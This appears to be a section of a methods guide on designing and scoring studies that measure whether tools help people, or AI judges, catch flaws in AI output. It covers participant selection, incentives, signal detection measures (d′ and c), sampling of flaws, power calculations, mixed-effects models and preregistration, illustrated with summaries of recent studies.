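Novices can reasonably stand in for experts when the task supplies all the knowledge it requires. The reference photographs did this for circuit boards. Two4Two does it by using imaginary animals, which nobody has prior knowledge of. If novices find a flaw in such a task, the tool must be displaying the evidence clearly enough for an untrained person to use.

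Novices are a poor substitute for experts when recognising the flaw takes specialist knowledge, or when experts already have good methods. If novices fail with a tool for reviewing medical reports, the cause may be the tool or their ignorance of medicine. Even if the tool helps them, it may not help experts, who would have caught the same errors without it. In its CriticGPT study, OpenAI chose a middle option, paid reviewers who already did similar work. A trial with a single expert auditor is no better than a novice study, because nobody can separate the auditor's skill from the effect of the tool.

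### Testing and training participants

Researchers should measure participants' expertise with a short test on similar items, taken without the tool before the study begins, instead of asking them about it. In one of the explanation conditions in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who said they immediately knew the answer judged the AI's answer correctly only 61.5 percent of the time, when guessing would have been right about half the time. That figure probably comes from few judgements, because the researchers had chosen people without expertise in the subjects. Expertise may also affect how much people like an explanation. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated explanations more positively than experts did, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

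Training should continue until people reach a set standard, such as reading eight out of ten practice heat maps correctly. The data scientists' tutorials show that handing out instructions isn't enough. More active help can work quickly. In the bird study, people who were stuck found bugs after the researchers described how others had used the tools. The control group needs the same amount of practice with its ordinary methods, or the tool's apparent benefit may come from the extra practice. But if real users will get no training, a study of well-trained participants will overstate how much the tool helps them.

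Senoner and colleagues required everyone to pass a tutorial before random assignment. All the factory workers passed, but 152 crowd workers failed. After further exclusions, only 430 of the original 861 crowd workers remained, so their results come from a selected half of those who signed up.

### Payment and exclusions

Pay can change how readily people flag items. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, but only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. The review excluded studies of debugging, though the same problem arises there.

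Suppose a study has five flawed programs and 15 clean ones. The researchers could pay participants 30 cents for each flawed program they flag and 10 cents for each clean one they pass. A perfect reviewer would then earn $3, while someone who flags everything or nothing would earn $1.50. If the researchers paid only for flagging flawed programs, at 60 cents each, participants could earn the full $3 by flagging everything. Paying 15 cents for every correct verdict is better than that, but someone who flags nothing would still earn $2.25.

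The crowd workers in the circuit board study could earn a bonus in proportion to the defects they labelled correctly. If false alarms did not reduce the bonus, it encouraged them to reject boards. The factory workers received only their normal salary, so the two groups differed in pay as well as expertise.

Some studies also deduct money for wrong answers, which may make people more careful but can discourage them from taking part. *Incentive-Tuning* considers another option, a larger bonus for being right when the AI is wrong. This would encourage people to look for the AI's mistakes, but that is the behaviour the study is trying to measure, so the bonus could affect the result.

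Researchers should choose their rules for excluding participants before they see any results, and the rules shouldn't depend on how well participants do the task. Kaur and colleagues removed 56 of 253 survey responses from data scientists because the written answers were identical or gibberish, which is a reasonable sign that someone wasn't trying. Excluding people who approve every item is riskier because, although they may be careless, they may also trust the AI completely, which the study should report.

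Excluding participants after random assignment can also make the groups less comparable. In their factory experiment, Senoner and colleagues used exclusion rules they had registered in advance, but excluded six of the 28 workers without heat maps and only two of the 28 with them. They therefore repeated the analysis with all 56 workers and found a gain of 8.1 points, close to the original 7.7.

### Analysing expertise

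A study that includes both experts and novices should randomly assign who gets the tool within each group, so that chance can't give the tool to most of the experts or to very few of them. It should then report the uplift for each group and test whether the two differ. Detecting a difference takes many more participants than detecting the uplift. Even with 336 people, the circuit board experiments didn't establish whether experts or novices gained more.

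## How should detection be scored?

Suppose code reviewers each judge 40 short programs, 20 with a planted bug and 20 clean. The invented figures below describe a typical reviewer with and without an AI critic.

| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs flagged | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Clean programs flagged | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Correct verdicts | 28 of 40 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

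With the critic, reviewers flag 15 percentage points more of the flawed programs, but also 15 points more of the clean ones, and their accuracy is 70 percent with or without it. They are more inclined to flag any program, but no better at telling flawed programs from clean ones. Scoring by hit rate alone would still show an uplift of 15 points. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the programs apart, measured by sensitivity (d′), from the inclination to flag them, measured by the criterion (c).

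### From two rates to d′ and c

The theory assumes that each program gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions follow a bell curve for clean programs and another of the same width, centered at a higher level of suspicion, for flawed programs. The curves overlap because some clean programs look odd and some bugs are well hidden. The reviewer flags every program that seems more suspicious than some threshold.

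d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and c is the distance from the midpoint between them to the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to work out both from the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The calculation uses a function called z, which converts a share into a position on a bell curve. z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the average. So z(0.5) is 0, because half of the curve lies below the average, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Most spreadsheets can calculate it.

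Without the critic, reviewers flag 20 percent of clean programs, so 80 percent of the clean curve lies below their threshold. That puts the threshold 0.84 standard deviations above the average clean program. They flag 60 percent of flawed programs, which puts the same threshold 0.25 standard deviations below the average flawed program. The two averages must therefore be 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 apart, and this is d′. The threshold lies 0.29 above the midpoint between them, and this is c. In general,

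d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

With the critic, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.35) is −0.39, so d′ is 1.06 and c is −0.14. A d′ of zero means a person can't tell flawed items from clean ones. A positive c means they lean towards passing items, and a negative c means they lean towards flagging them. The critic barely changed d′ but moved reviewers from leaning towards passing items to leaning towards flagging them.

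If shown one flawed and one clean program side by side, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.09 would pick out the flawed one about 78 percent of the time, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.06 about 77 percent of the time.

A lower threshold can be worthwhile. The reviewers catch three more bugs but raise three more false alarms, which is a good trade if a missed bug does more harm than a false alarm. When few programs have bugs, though, each extra bug caught comes with more false alarms. The company could probably get the same result without the tool by asking reviewers to flag anything they have doubts about.

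The distinction also affects how to fix poor performance. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Usually the inspectors have become less willing to reject items but can still tell good ones from bad, so a remedy meant to sharpen their perception would fail.

### Where the formulas need care

Studies differ in what they count as a hit. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were right, and a hit was calling a right answer right. In one condition, the AI showed high confidence when it was likely to be wrong, and participants at first accepted 51 percent of the right answers and 68 percent of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.44. Their d′ was negative because they were following a misleading signal, though a negative d′ can also arise by chance. It rose with practice, as it did in the other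 conditions, so they were learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to study when language models act, and there a hit is a model acting when it should.

If participants flag every flawed item or no clean ones, z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of flawed and clean items, but the resulting d′ can mislead in a small study. In the final experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, results with the two displays differed by only two false alarms, yet the corrected d′ is 1.38 for the old display and 2.15 for the new one, which looks like a large gain in sensitivity. The calculation also pools everyone's answers, which makes sense only if participants are about equally sensitive and equally ready to flag. For a study of this size, the raw counts are more informative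 than d′.

d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width especially doubtful, and it is easy to see why it might fail for bugs, since some are glaring and others almost invisible. Yes-or-no verdicts can't test this assumption, but ratings can. Participants could rate each program from 1 (certainly clean) to 6 (certainly flawed). Counting only the sixes as flags gives one pair of hit and false alarm rates, counting fives and sixes gives another, and so on. A graph of the hit rate against the false alarm rate for all these pairs is called an ROC curve. The area under it is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes, wherever they set their threshold.

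### Thresholds that accuracy doesn't reveal

Two studies from 2026 show how much an accuracy figure can hide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. The puzzles included misleading clues. Some participants worked without AI. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, either with or without additional material. Another group could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation. A hit meant recognising a theme that was present, so the study tested decisions made with AI help, not the ability to find flaws in an AI.

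Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people with recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Compared with having no AI, recommendations lowered c by 0.19 when they came alone, by 0.21 when people could also explore alternatives, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. When people had AI without recommendations, c did not differ significantly from its value with no AI.

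Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. The name is a little unfair, because people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present (estimated baseline 1.16), and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Still, comparing accuracy alone would not have shown that the recommendations changed the kind of mistakes people made.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. Their evidence is that participants' knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c. This suggests that people with more and less knowledge had similar thresholds on average, but it doesn't show that recommendations moved both groups' thresholds equally. The participants were also all laypeople, so the study didn't test experts.

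The other study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), used five AI models as judges instead of people. They checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, making 4,551 judgements in total. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one. If it broke one, the judges could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its own work. The table shows the results when the reviews did not have the restaurants' names on them.

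| Assistant's account of its work | Accuracy | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed walkthrough | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough with an extra claim of verification | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Chen and colleagues argue that detailed accounts lowered the AI overseers' accuracy by making them more suspicious, not by making them worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. This is plausible, but the evidence that d′ held steady is weak because the overseers caught almost every error. Between the top row and the detailed walkthrough, the share of errors they missed fell from 1.4 percent to zero, or about four judgements out of 285. Errors that were harder to spot would have made a better test.

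The size of the shift depended on the model. With the most elaborate account, the false alarm rate of Qwen3-next-80B, an open-weight model, rose from 58 to 96 percent. The rates of two Claude models, now superseded, rose much less, from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that in 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, a detailed walkthrough would prevent seven misses but add 105 false alarms. It would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

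Thresholds can also vary from item to item. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 programmers on assertions written by two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result obeys a rule. Participants recognised 49 percent of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26 percent of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.3.

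The researchers had a correct and an incorrect assertion for each function and showed them to different people. For a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, 10 percent of people rejected the incorrect assertion and 8 percent rejected the correct one. For a function about matching brackets, 82 percent rejected each assertion. In neither case could people tell the two apart. With only the incorrect assertions, the first flaw would have seemed very hard to find and the second very easy. These were among the most extreme of the 26 functions, and only about 10 to 17 people judged each assertion, but they are a good reason to make a clean version of each flawed item.

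### Naming the flaw

A reviewer may flag a flawed program because they dislike its style, without noticing the bug. The flag still counts as a hit, although the programmer doesn't learn what to fix. To avoid this, researchers can ask participants to say what is wrong and check their explanations against the answer key.

Checking whether reviewers described the bug correctly can change the verdict on a tool. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that reviewers correctly described the bug in 7 of their 12 hits without the critic and in 14 of their 15 hits with it. d′ would be almost the same, but the critic would have doubled the number of bugs that someone could fix. The study should report both results, since the critic also led to more false alarms.

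Chen and colleagues call a hit "right-reason" when the overseer identifies the actual problem. In their study, overseers named the requirement that the recommendation broke in 98 percent of hits, so they were not catching errors just by rejecting nearly everything.

The reasons overseers give for their mistakes are useful too. When the AI overseers rejected good recommendations, about 60 percent of the reasons they gave were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this complaint and greatly reduced the false alarms, although three of the five models still became more suspicious as the accounts grew more detailed. Stated reasons don't prove what caused a decision, but the researchers tested this explanation by changing the display.

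Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly found, in an earlier experiment with 12 participants, that those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants caught 39 percent of the errors with a flowchart of that process, the worst result of any display, and 65 percent with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but the participants' reasons led the researchers to build their final display around the checklist.

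### Speed and confidence

A tool is useful if it helps people find the same flaws in half the time, or if it makes them less confident when they are wrong, because an unsure reviewer may ask for a second opinion. Researchers should therefore record how long each verdict takes and how confident the participant is in it, then report the averages separately for hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes.

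The final experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows why the breakdown matters. The table gives its main results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
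| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), when they missed one | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With the new display, the 12 participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster, were not meaningfully more accurate, and were more confident when they missed an error. The time saving is uncertain because its interval includes zero, and across all answers it was only about 12 seconds. The increase in confidence is more worrying, but it is based on only about 11 missed errors with each display. Both comparisons also depend on which errors people happened to catch or miss, which random assignment doesn't balance.

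The new display put a green tick next to each requirement the agent rated as met, even when that rating was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. They also note that participants could use a web browser and that many did the agent's task themselves. This may have made the results for the two displays more similar than they would be in everyday use, when people are less willing to make that effort.

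The programmers that Kaufman and colleagues tested were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases, whether or not the assertion was correct. Explanations that left out part of what an assertion checked raised confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 for no explanation, but did not improve accuracy, which was 54 percent with these explanations and 63 percent without any.

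Time spent was a better guide to whether programmers caught an error. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they missed. This doesn't prove that slowing people down would help, since they may spend longer on an assertion because they have already noticed something odd. But a tool that makes reviewers faster could still cut short the search that finds errors, so a gain in speed counts in its favour only if the hit rate doesn't fall.

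### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed people from checking an agent's work through to fixing it. Their 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a silent defect that the automatic tests missed, and in two it had a defect that made the tests fail. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

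Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, so the average depends as much on the researchers' choice of defects as on the participants. The rate also rose with experience, from 17 percent among beginners to 57 percent among advanced programmers, though each of those groups had only six or seven people.

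By studying what people typed, tested and asked the agent, the researchers could see where the search broke down.

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following all of these steps. Most of the failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, participants had the evidence but misread it. A tool that suggests better tests would help with uninformative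 checks but not with misread evidence, and a designer can't tell from d′ alone which problem to work on.

Participants left a silent defect in place 43 times, and in 34 of those cases (79 percent) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, but presumably they spent some of the extra time on the repair. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one of their silent defects and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves highly were not more thorough than others, so these ratings are useful only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks.

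After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. One participant said that learning of a failure made them suspect a trap and check more carefully. Suspicion alone can't fix a bug, so scoring repairs gives some protection against rewarding lucky guesses. But a repair rate covers only defective code, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Counting how often participants tried to fix code that was already correct would have shown whether their greater suspicion also led to more false alarms.

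The order of the tasks may also matter. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. It is still a good reason to vary the order of flawed and clean items in the same way for people with and without a tool.

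### Ratings and proxy tasks

Asking people which tool they prefer is much easier than any of this, but they may prefer the tool that helps them less. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of explaining a simulated AI's judgements about whether a plate of food exceeded a certain fat level. One showed photographs of similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was right 75 percent of the time.

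In an experiment with a proxy task, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide about plates of food. They were right 64 percent of the time whether the AI explained its decisions by showing similar plates or by listing ingredients, and 62 percent of them preferred the AI that showed similar plates. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the food themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. This time 63 percent preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65 percent trusted it more.

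But the people who judged the food were better at catching the AI's errors when they saw similar plates. When the AI was wrong, they were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent when they saw ingredients. A designer who went by preference or trust in the real task would have chosen to show ingredients, and people would have missed more errors. The proxy task would not have revealed this difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

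If overruling the AI counts as flagging its answer, we can calculate d′ and c from these results. With similar plates, people overruled 63 percent of wrong recommendations and 22 percent of right ones, for a d′ of 1.10 and a c of 0.22. With ingredients, they overruled 48 and 19 percent, for a d′ of 0.83 and a c of 0.46. The similar plates seem to have done better partly because they helped people recognise errors and partly because people were more willing to disagree with the AI.

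The researchers also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while judging the food. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, which matches the result of the proxy task but not the real one. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people think harder about them. The sample is too small to establish this, but asking participants to name the flaw or justify a verdict could have the same effect in any study. It is safer to collect the verdict before the reason, and to ask people with and without the tool the same questions.

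## How many participants and how many flaws are needed?

Most researchers who test explanation tools on people don't say how they chose the number of participants. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies from 2012 to mid-2022. Of these, 194 (88 percent) gave no reason for their sample size, not even a practical one such as a limited budget. The 26 that gave a reason tended to have more participants.

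Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the papers (68 percent) drew at least one conclusion about users or people in general. Under their strict standard, a paper counted if it used wording like "users prefer" instead of "participants preferred", even if it stated the limits elsewhere. The 68 percent therefore partly reflects writing style, but 127 of those 150 papers also gave no reason for their sample size.

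User evaluations of explainable AI in healthcare often have few participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 studies, which had 34.5 participants on average. Among the quantitative studies, 21 (about half) had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of these listed the small sample as a limitation.

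Some researchers justify their sample size by comparing it with what is usual in their field. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) defends its 100 participants partly by citing an earlier finding that the median study at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference, had 20 participants, and three-quarters had 46 or fewer. The paper also calculates how many participants it needed, which is a much better justification because a field's usual sample may be too small.

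All these figures count people. The precision of a detection study also depends on how many flaws it includes.

### Flaws are a sample too

Researchers who test an AI critic on four planted bugs usually want to know whether it helps reviewers find bugs in general. Their four bugs are a sample of the bugs they could have planted, just as their participants are a sample of the reviewers they could have recruited. If the critic happens to help more with those four than with other bugs, the measured uplift will be too high no matter how many people take part.

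Psychologists met this problem in experiments with words, and Herbert Clark made it widely known in 1973. Someone who compares memory under two conditions uses one list of words but wants the result to hold for other words too. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that researchers typically average each person's score over the whole list and then compare the averages. This ignores the chance that another list would have given a different result, so researchers report too many effects that don't exist. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that the rate of false findings was, in extreme cases, at least ten times what it should have been.

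The main concern is flaws that suit the tool unusually well or badly, as the snow in the husky pictures suited LIME. Differences in difficulty matter less. A well-hidden bug lowers the hit rate of people with and without the tool, so it doesn't distort the comparison as long as both groups see the same bugs.

### What more people can't fix

Suppose each group has n people, and everyone sees the same m flaws. From the formulas in Judd and colleagues, the variance of the measured uplift is

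τ²/m + 2σp²/n + 2σe²/(nm)

The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured uplift typically falls from the true uplift. τ is how much the tool's effect varies from flaw to flaw, σp is how much people vary in their ability to find flaws, and σe is the remaining noise in a single verdict.

This example uses τ = 0.20, σp = 0.15 and σe = 0.45, which are invented but plausible values. A τ of 0.20 means the uplift on a particular flaw typically differs from the average uplift by about 20 percentage points. If the average were 15 points and the effects followed a bell curve, the tool would make people worse at finding nearly a quarter of flaws. The noise, σe, is large because each verdict is either a hit or a miss.

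With 50 people per group and four flaws, the variance is

0.0100 + 0.0009 + 0.0020 = 0.0129

and the standard error is about 0.11, or 11 points. More than three-quarters of the variance comes from the choice of flaws. Recruiting 500 people per group cuts the other two terms to a tenth but leaves the first unchanged, so the standard error only falls to 10 points. Keeping 50 people per group and using 25 flaws reduces it to 5 points.

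Researchers usually want a study to have at least 80 percent power, meaning at least an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, describe this convention as a compromise between certainty and cost. The smallest uplift that a large study can detect with 80 percent power is about 2.8 standard errors. With few flaws, the smallest detectable uplift is larger, because researchers have to estimate τ from those same flaws, and four flaws give only a rough estimate. The last column of the table allows for this with the approximation that Judd and colleagues use.

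| People per group | Flaws | Standard error | 2.8 standard errors | Smallest uplift reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 11 points | 32 points | 45 points |
| 500 | 4 | 10 points | 28 points | 43 points |
| 12 | 25 | 8 points | 23 points | 24 points |
| 50 | 25 | 5 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| 500 | 25 | 4 points | 12 points | 12 points |

Under these assumptions, a study with 12 people per group and 25 flaws is more precise than one with 500 people per group and four flaws, although it collects 300 verdicts per group instead of 2,000.

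*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) showed that, with a fixed set of items, power typically approaches a maximum below 100 percent as the number of participants grows. In this example, if the true uplift were 20 points, a study with four flaws would detect it less than a third of the time even with unlimited participants. A study with 50 people per group and 25 flaws would detect it about 96 percent of the time. When people audit whole models, each flawed model counts as one flaw, so using only a handful of models limits power in the same way.

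Researchers who analyze only each person's average score leave out the first term of the formula. With 500 people per group and four flaws, they would calculate a standard error of 1.7 points when the real one is 10. If the tool's average effect across all flaws were zero, they would still report a significant benefit or harm about 74 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent with 50 people per group. Recruiting more people therefore makes this analysis more likely to produce a false conclusion about flaws in general.

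A study also needs enough clean items, because a tool may cause many false alarms on one clean program and none on another. A study with 25 flawed programs and four clean ones will measure the change in the hit rate fairly well but the change in the false alarm rate badly.

### Planning the number of flaws

Nobody knows τ before the study. If it were 0.10 instead of 0.20, the standard error with 50 people per group and four flaws would be 7 points instead of 11. Researchers can roughly estimate τ from a pilot that includes several flaws, then check how the design would perform if the true value were higher.

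Researchers can also simulate the study. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), which tested when people change their minds to agree with an AI, fitted a statistical model to data from 57 pilot participants. It used the model to generate artificial experiments with 100 to 500 people and chose a target of 300, with an expected power above 80 percent. Brysbaert and Stevens recommend simulation because it works for any design, while ready-made formulas cover only simple ones.

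Time limits how many flaws each person can judge. The coding tasks with silent defects took about six to eleven minutes each, so 25 flawed programs and 25 clean ones would fill most of a working day. Judd and colleagues suggest giving different sets of items to different people. Suppose each group has 50 people and each person can judge only five flaws. If everyone judges the same five, the standard error is about 10 points. If the researchers instead prepare five sets of five flaws and have ten people from each group judge each set, the standard error falls to about 6 points with the same number of verdicts, but the researchers have to plant and check 20 more flaws.

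Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with the advice to use dozens of items. He argues that five to ten can be more than enough in many experiments if researchers choose them carefully, so that any effect arises for the reason they propose. He also wants them to report the result for each item. In one experiment that he reanalysed, participants chose partners for a task from photographs of people in open or closed poses. For the photographs of Black people, pose made almost no difference on average (23 versus 22 percent), and the original authors concluded that it had no influence. But pose had a significant effect for about half of the people in those photographs. Participants chose one man 47 percent of the time when he was in a closed pose and 13 percent when he was in an open one.

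An AI critic with an average uplift of zero could similarly help people find missing checks but distract them from arithmetic errors. Researchers should therefore publish the uplift for each flaw, along with how much variation they would expect from chance. Simonsohn's smaller numbers are reasonable for testing why a tool works. They are less suitable for claiming that it helps reviewers find bugs in general, because an average over five flaws depends too much on which five the researchers picked. Researchers still need to choose a larger set carefully, since we learn little about other mistakes from 25 versions of the same one.

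### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect of a tool while allowing for differences between people and between items. The researchers enter each verdict as a separate row, recording who gave it, which item it was about, whether the person had the tool and whether they flagged the item. Brysbaert and Stevens describe four kinds of variation that such a model can include. In a detection study, they would be:

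- Some people find more flaws than others.
- Some flaws are easier to find than others.
- The tool helps some people more than others.
- The tool helps more with some flaws than with others.

Statisticians call a difference in overall level a random intercept and a difference in the tool's effect a random slope. The random slope for flaws corresponds to τ in the formula. If each person works only with the tool or only without it, the statistical model can't estimate how much the tool's effect varies between people.

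Researchers can easily leave out the slope for items. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested how well 320 people understood AI explanations, using a model with random intercepts for participants and questions but no random slopes. The analysis therefore allowed some questions to be harder than others, but did not allow the new display to help more with some questions than with others. Its results may be less certain than they appear if the goal is to generalise to new questions. The researchers also based their planned sample size only on the number of people needed, which they calculated as about 53 in each of six conditions.

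Judd and colleagues generally recommend including every source of variation that the design allows researchers to estimate. Complex models sometimes fail to produce estimates, and researchers may then have to drop a term. They should drop one that is plausibly close to zero, and it is hard to argue that the slope for flaws is. If the model includes clean items and uses the z function from signal detection theory, it can also estimate changes in d′ and c directly.

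A mixed-effects model can't make up for a poor choice of flaws. With only four flaws, the model will usually give an appropriately wide margin of error, but researchers will still know little about the tool's effect on other flaws.

### Testing each person with and without the tool

To counterbalance a within-subjects study, researchers can divide the flaws into two similar sets, A and B, and randomly assign each participant to one of four schedules.

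| Schedule | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A with the tool | Set B without it |
| 2 | Set B with the tool | Set A without it |
| 3 | Set A without the tool | Set B with it |
| 4 | Set B without the tool | Set A with it |

Each set appears equally often with and without the tool and in each half, so an easier set doesn't favour either condition.

With the earlier values, and an uplift that varies by 10 points between people, 50 people in total and 25 flaws would give a standard error of about 5 points. The between-subjects design needed 100 people for the same precision. *Bloom* (2025), a study of an AI system for changing behaviour, similarly calculated that it needed at least 15 participants to test for improvement within each person, but at least 52 to compare two groups. It had 54, and acknowledged that this was too few to detect small or moderate differences between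 the groups.

A within-subjects design doesn't remove the limit set by the number of flaws. With four flaws, two in each set, the standard error for 50 people would still be about 12 points.

Reviewers who use the tool in the first half may also apply what they learned from it in the second. For example, a reviewer who has seen an AI critic point out missing checks may keep looking for them when working without the critic. This would raise their score without the tool and make the uplift look too small. Swapping the order for half the reviewers doesn't cancel the effect, because those who start without the tool haven't learned anything from it yet. Researchers can check for the effect by using only first-half results to compare reviewers who started with the tool to those who started without it, but comparing different people is less precise. If they expect a large carryover effect, they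 should use separate groups from the start.

### Preregistration and multiple comparisons

Preregistration means recording a study's plan in a public, dated document before collecting the data. For a detection study, the plan should name the main outcome, the number of people and flaws, the rules for excluding participants, and the statistical model. It should also state when the researchers will stop recruiting, because someone who keeps adding people until the result is significant will eventually get a significant result even if the tool has no effect.

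Brysbaert and Stevens describe how researchers sometimes rewrite their hypotheses to fit the results. For example, if an AI critic has no overall uplift but seems to help beginners with long programs, they may present the study as if it had been designed to test that case. With enough subgroups, one will usually show a difference by chance. Researchers can still report such a result in a preregistered study, but readers can see that it wasn't the original hypothesis and needs a new test.

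The plan should also allow for exclusions. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) calculated that it needed at least 750 participants. It recruited 1,401 and, under preregistered rules, excluded those who admitted answering randomly, failed an attention check or responded too fast, which left 759. If it had recruited only 750 and lost people at the same rate, it would have had about 400.

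Measuring many outcomes raises the chance of a false finding. If a tool has no effect and researchers test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold, they have about a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Naming one main outcome avoids much of this problem, and a correction for multiple comparisons can address the rest.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) uses the Holm correction, which tests p-values in order from smallest to largest. Suppose a study has four comparisons with p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The smallest is significant because it is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The next is above its threshold of 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167, so the procedure stops with one significant result. Without the correction, there would have been three. The stricter thresholds also make real effects harder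 to detect, which is a good reason not to test unnecessary outcomes.

### When a result is not significant

A non-significant result from a dozen people doesn't show that a tool is useless. In a counterbalanced study with four flaws, 12 people might each judge two flawed items with a tool and two without. With the same values as before, the standard error would be about 17 points, so the study would probably miss an uplift of 30 points. In the 12-person study of displays for AI agents, the interval for the effect on accuracy ran from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit.

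*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. The trial had only a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference the researchers considered worthwhile.

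Peters and Carman come close to the same mistake in their review of sample sizes. In quantitative studies, they found no significant link between broad conclusions and larger samples (p = 0.061), and took this to suggest that many of the conclusions lacked support. When they excluded papers that had not yet passed peer review, the link was significant (p = 0.027).

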